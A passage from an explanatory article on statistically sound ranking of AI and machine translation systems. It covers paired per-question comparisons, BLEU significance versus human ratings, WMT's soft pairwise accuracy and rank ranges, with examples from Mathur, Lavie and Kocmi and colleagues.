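Publishing each system's answer to every question lets other people calculate these numbers, and it can also make a ranking more precise. Suppose system A is right on 820 of 1,000 questions and system B on 800. Without the individual answers, readers have to treat the scores as unrelated, and the two-point lead is only 1.1 times its standard error, which could easily be luck. But suppose the answers show that only A was right on 40 questions and only B was right on 20. The lead is then 2.6 times its standard error. If those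 counts were 160 and 140 instead, the lead would again be weak evidence. Similarity is useful here because a small lead is stronger evidence of a real difference when two systems are right and wrong on mostly the same questions.

Before using a proxy to rank close systems, people can test it on close pairs whose true order they know. Mathur and colleagues did this for 1,362 pairs of translation systems, grouped by the difference in their automatic scores. When BLEU, one such score, showed a statistically significant lead of up to three points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half the cases. Even for leads of three to five points, they found none in about a quarter. Researchers at the time commonly published improvements of one or two points. Users can learn from such a test how large a lead must be to be meaningful, which they can't learn from a correlation.

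Adding a second proxy often doesn't correct the first one's mistakes. Mathur and colleagues compared five automatic measures and found that more than half of the wrong decisions made with any one of them were also made with the other four. When measures agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, as models can be.

WMT now also tests its automatic measures on pairs of systems. Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy, a score that accounts for uncertainty. For each pair, it compares how strongly the automatic scores and the human ratings support the claim that the first system is better. If the human ratings put this at 50% and the automatic measure puts it at 99%, the measure scores 0.51 for that pair, while a perfect match scores 1. A measure therefore scores lower if it strongly favors one system when the human ratings show no clear difference. If the final ranking will include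 systems whose developers trained them on the measure, the test should include such systems too, because results for other systems may not apply to them.

Rankings can also show how uncertain each place is. Kocmi and colleagues gave every translation system a range of ranks by moving up and down the list from that system until they reached one that was significantly different. For English to Ukrainian, the top three systems scored 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5, and all three received a range of first to third, whereas a plain list would have shown the system with 90.3 as the winner.

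These ranges account for chance variation in the scores, but they don't correct for bias in the proxy. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT was well ahead of every other system on AutoRank. A range calculated from those scores would probably have put it firmly in first place, but the human ratings put it between 11th and 16th.
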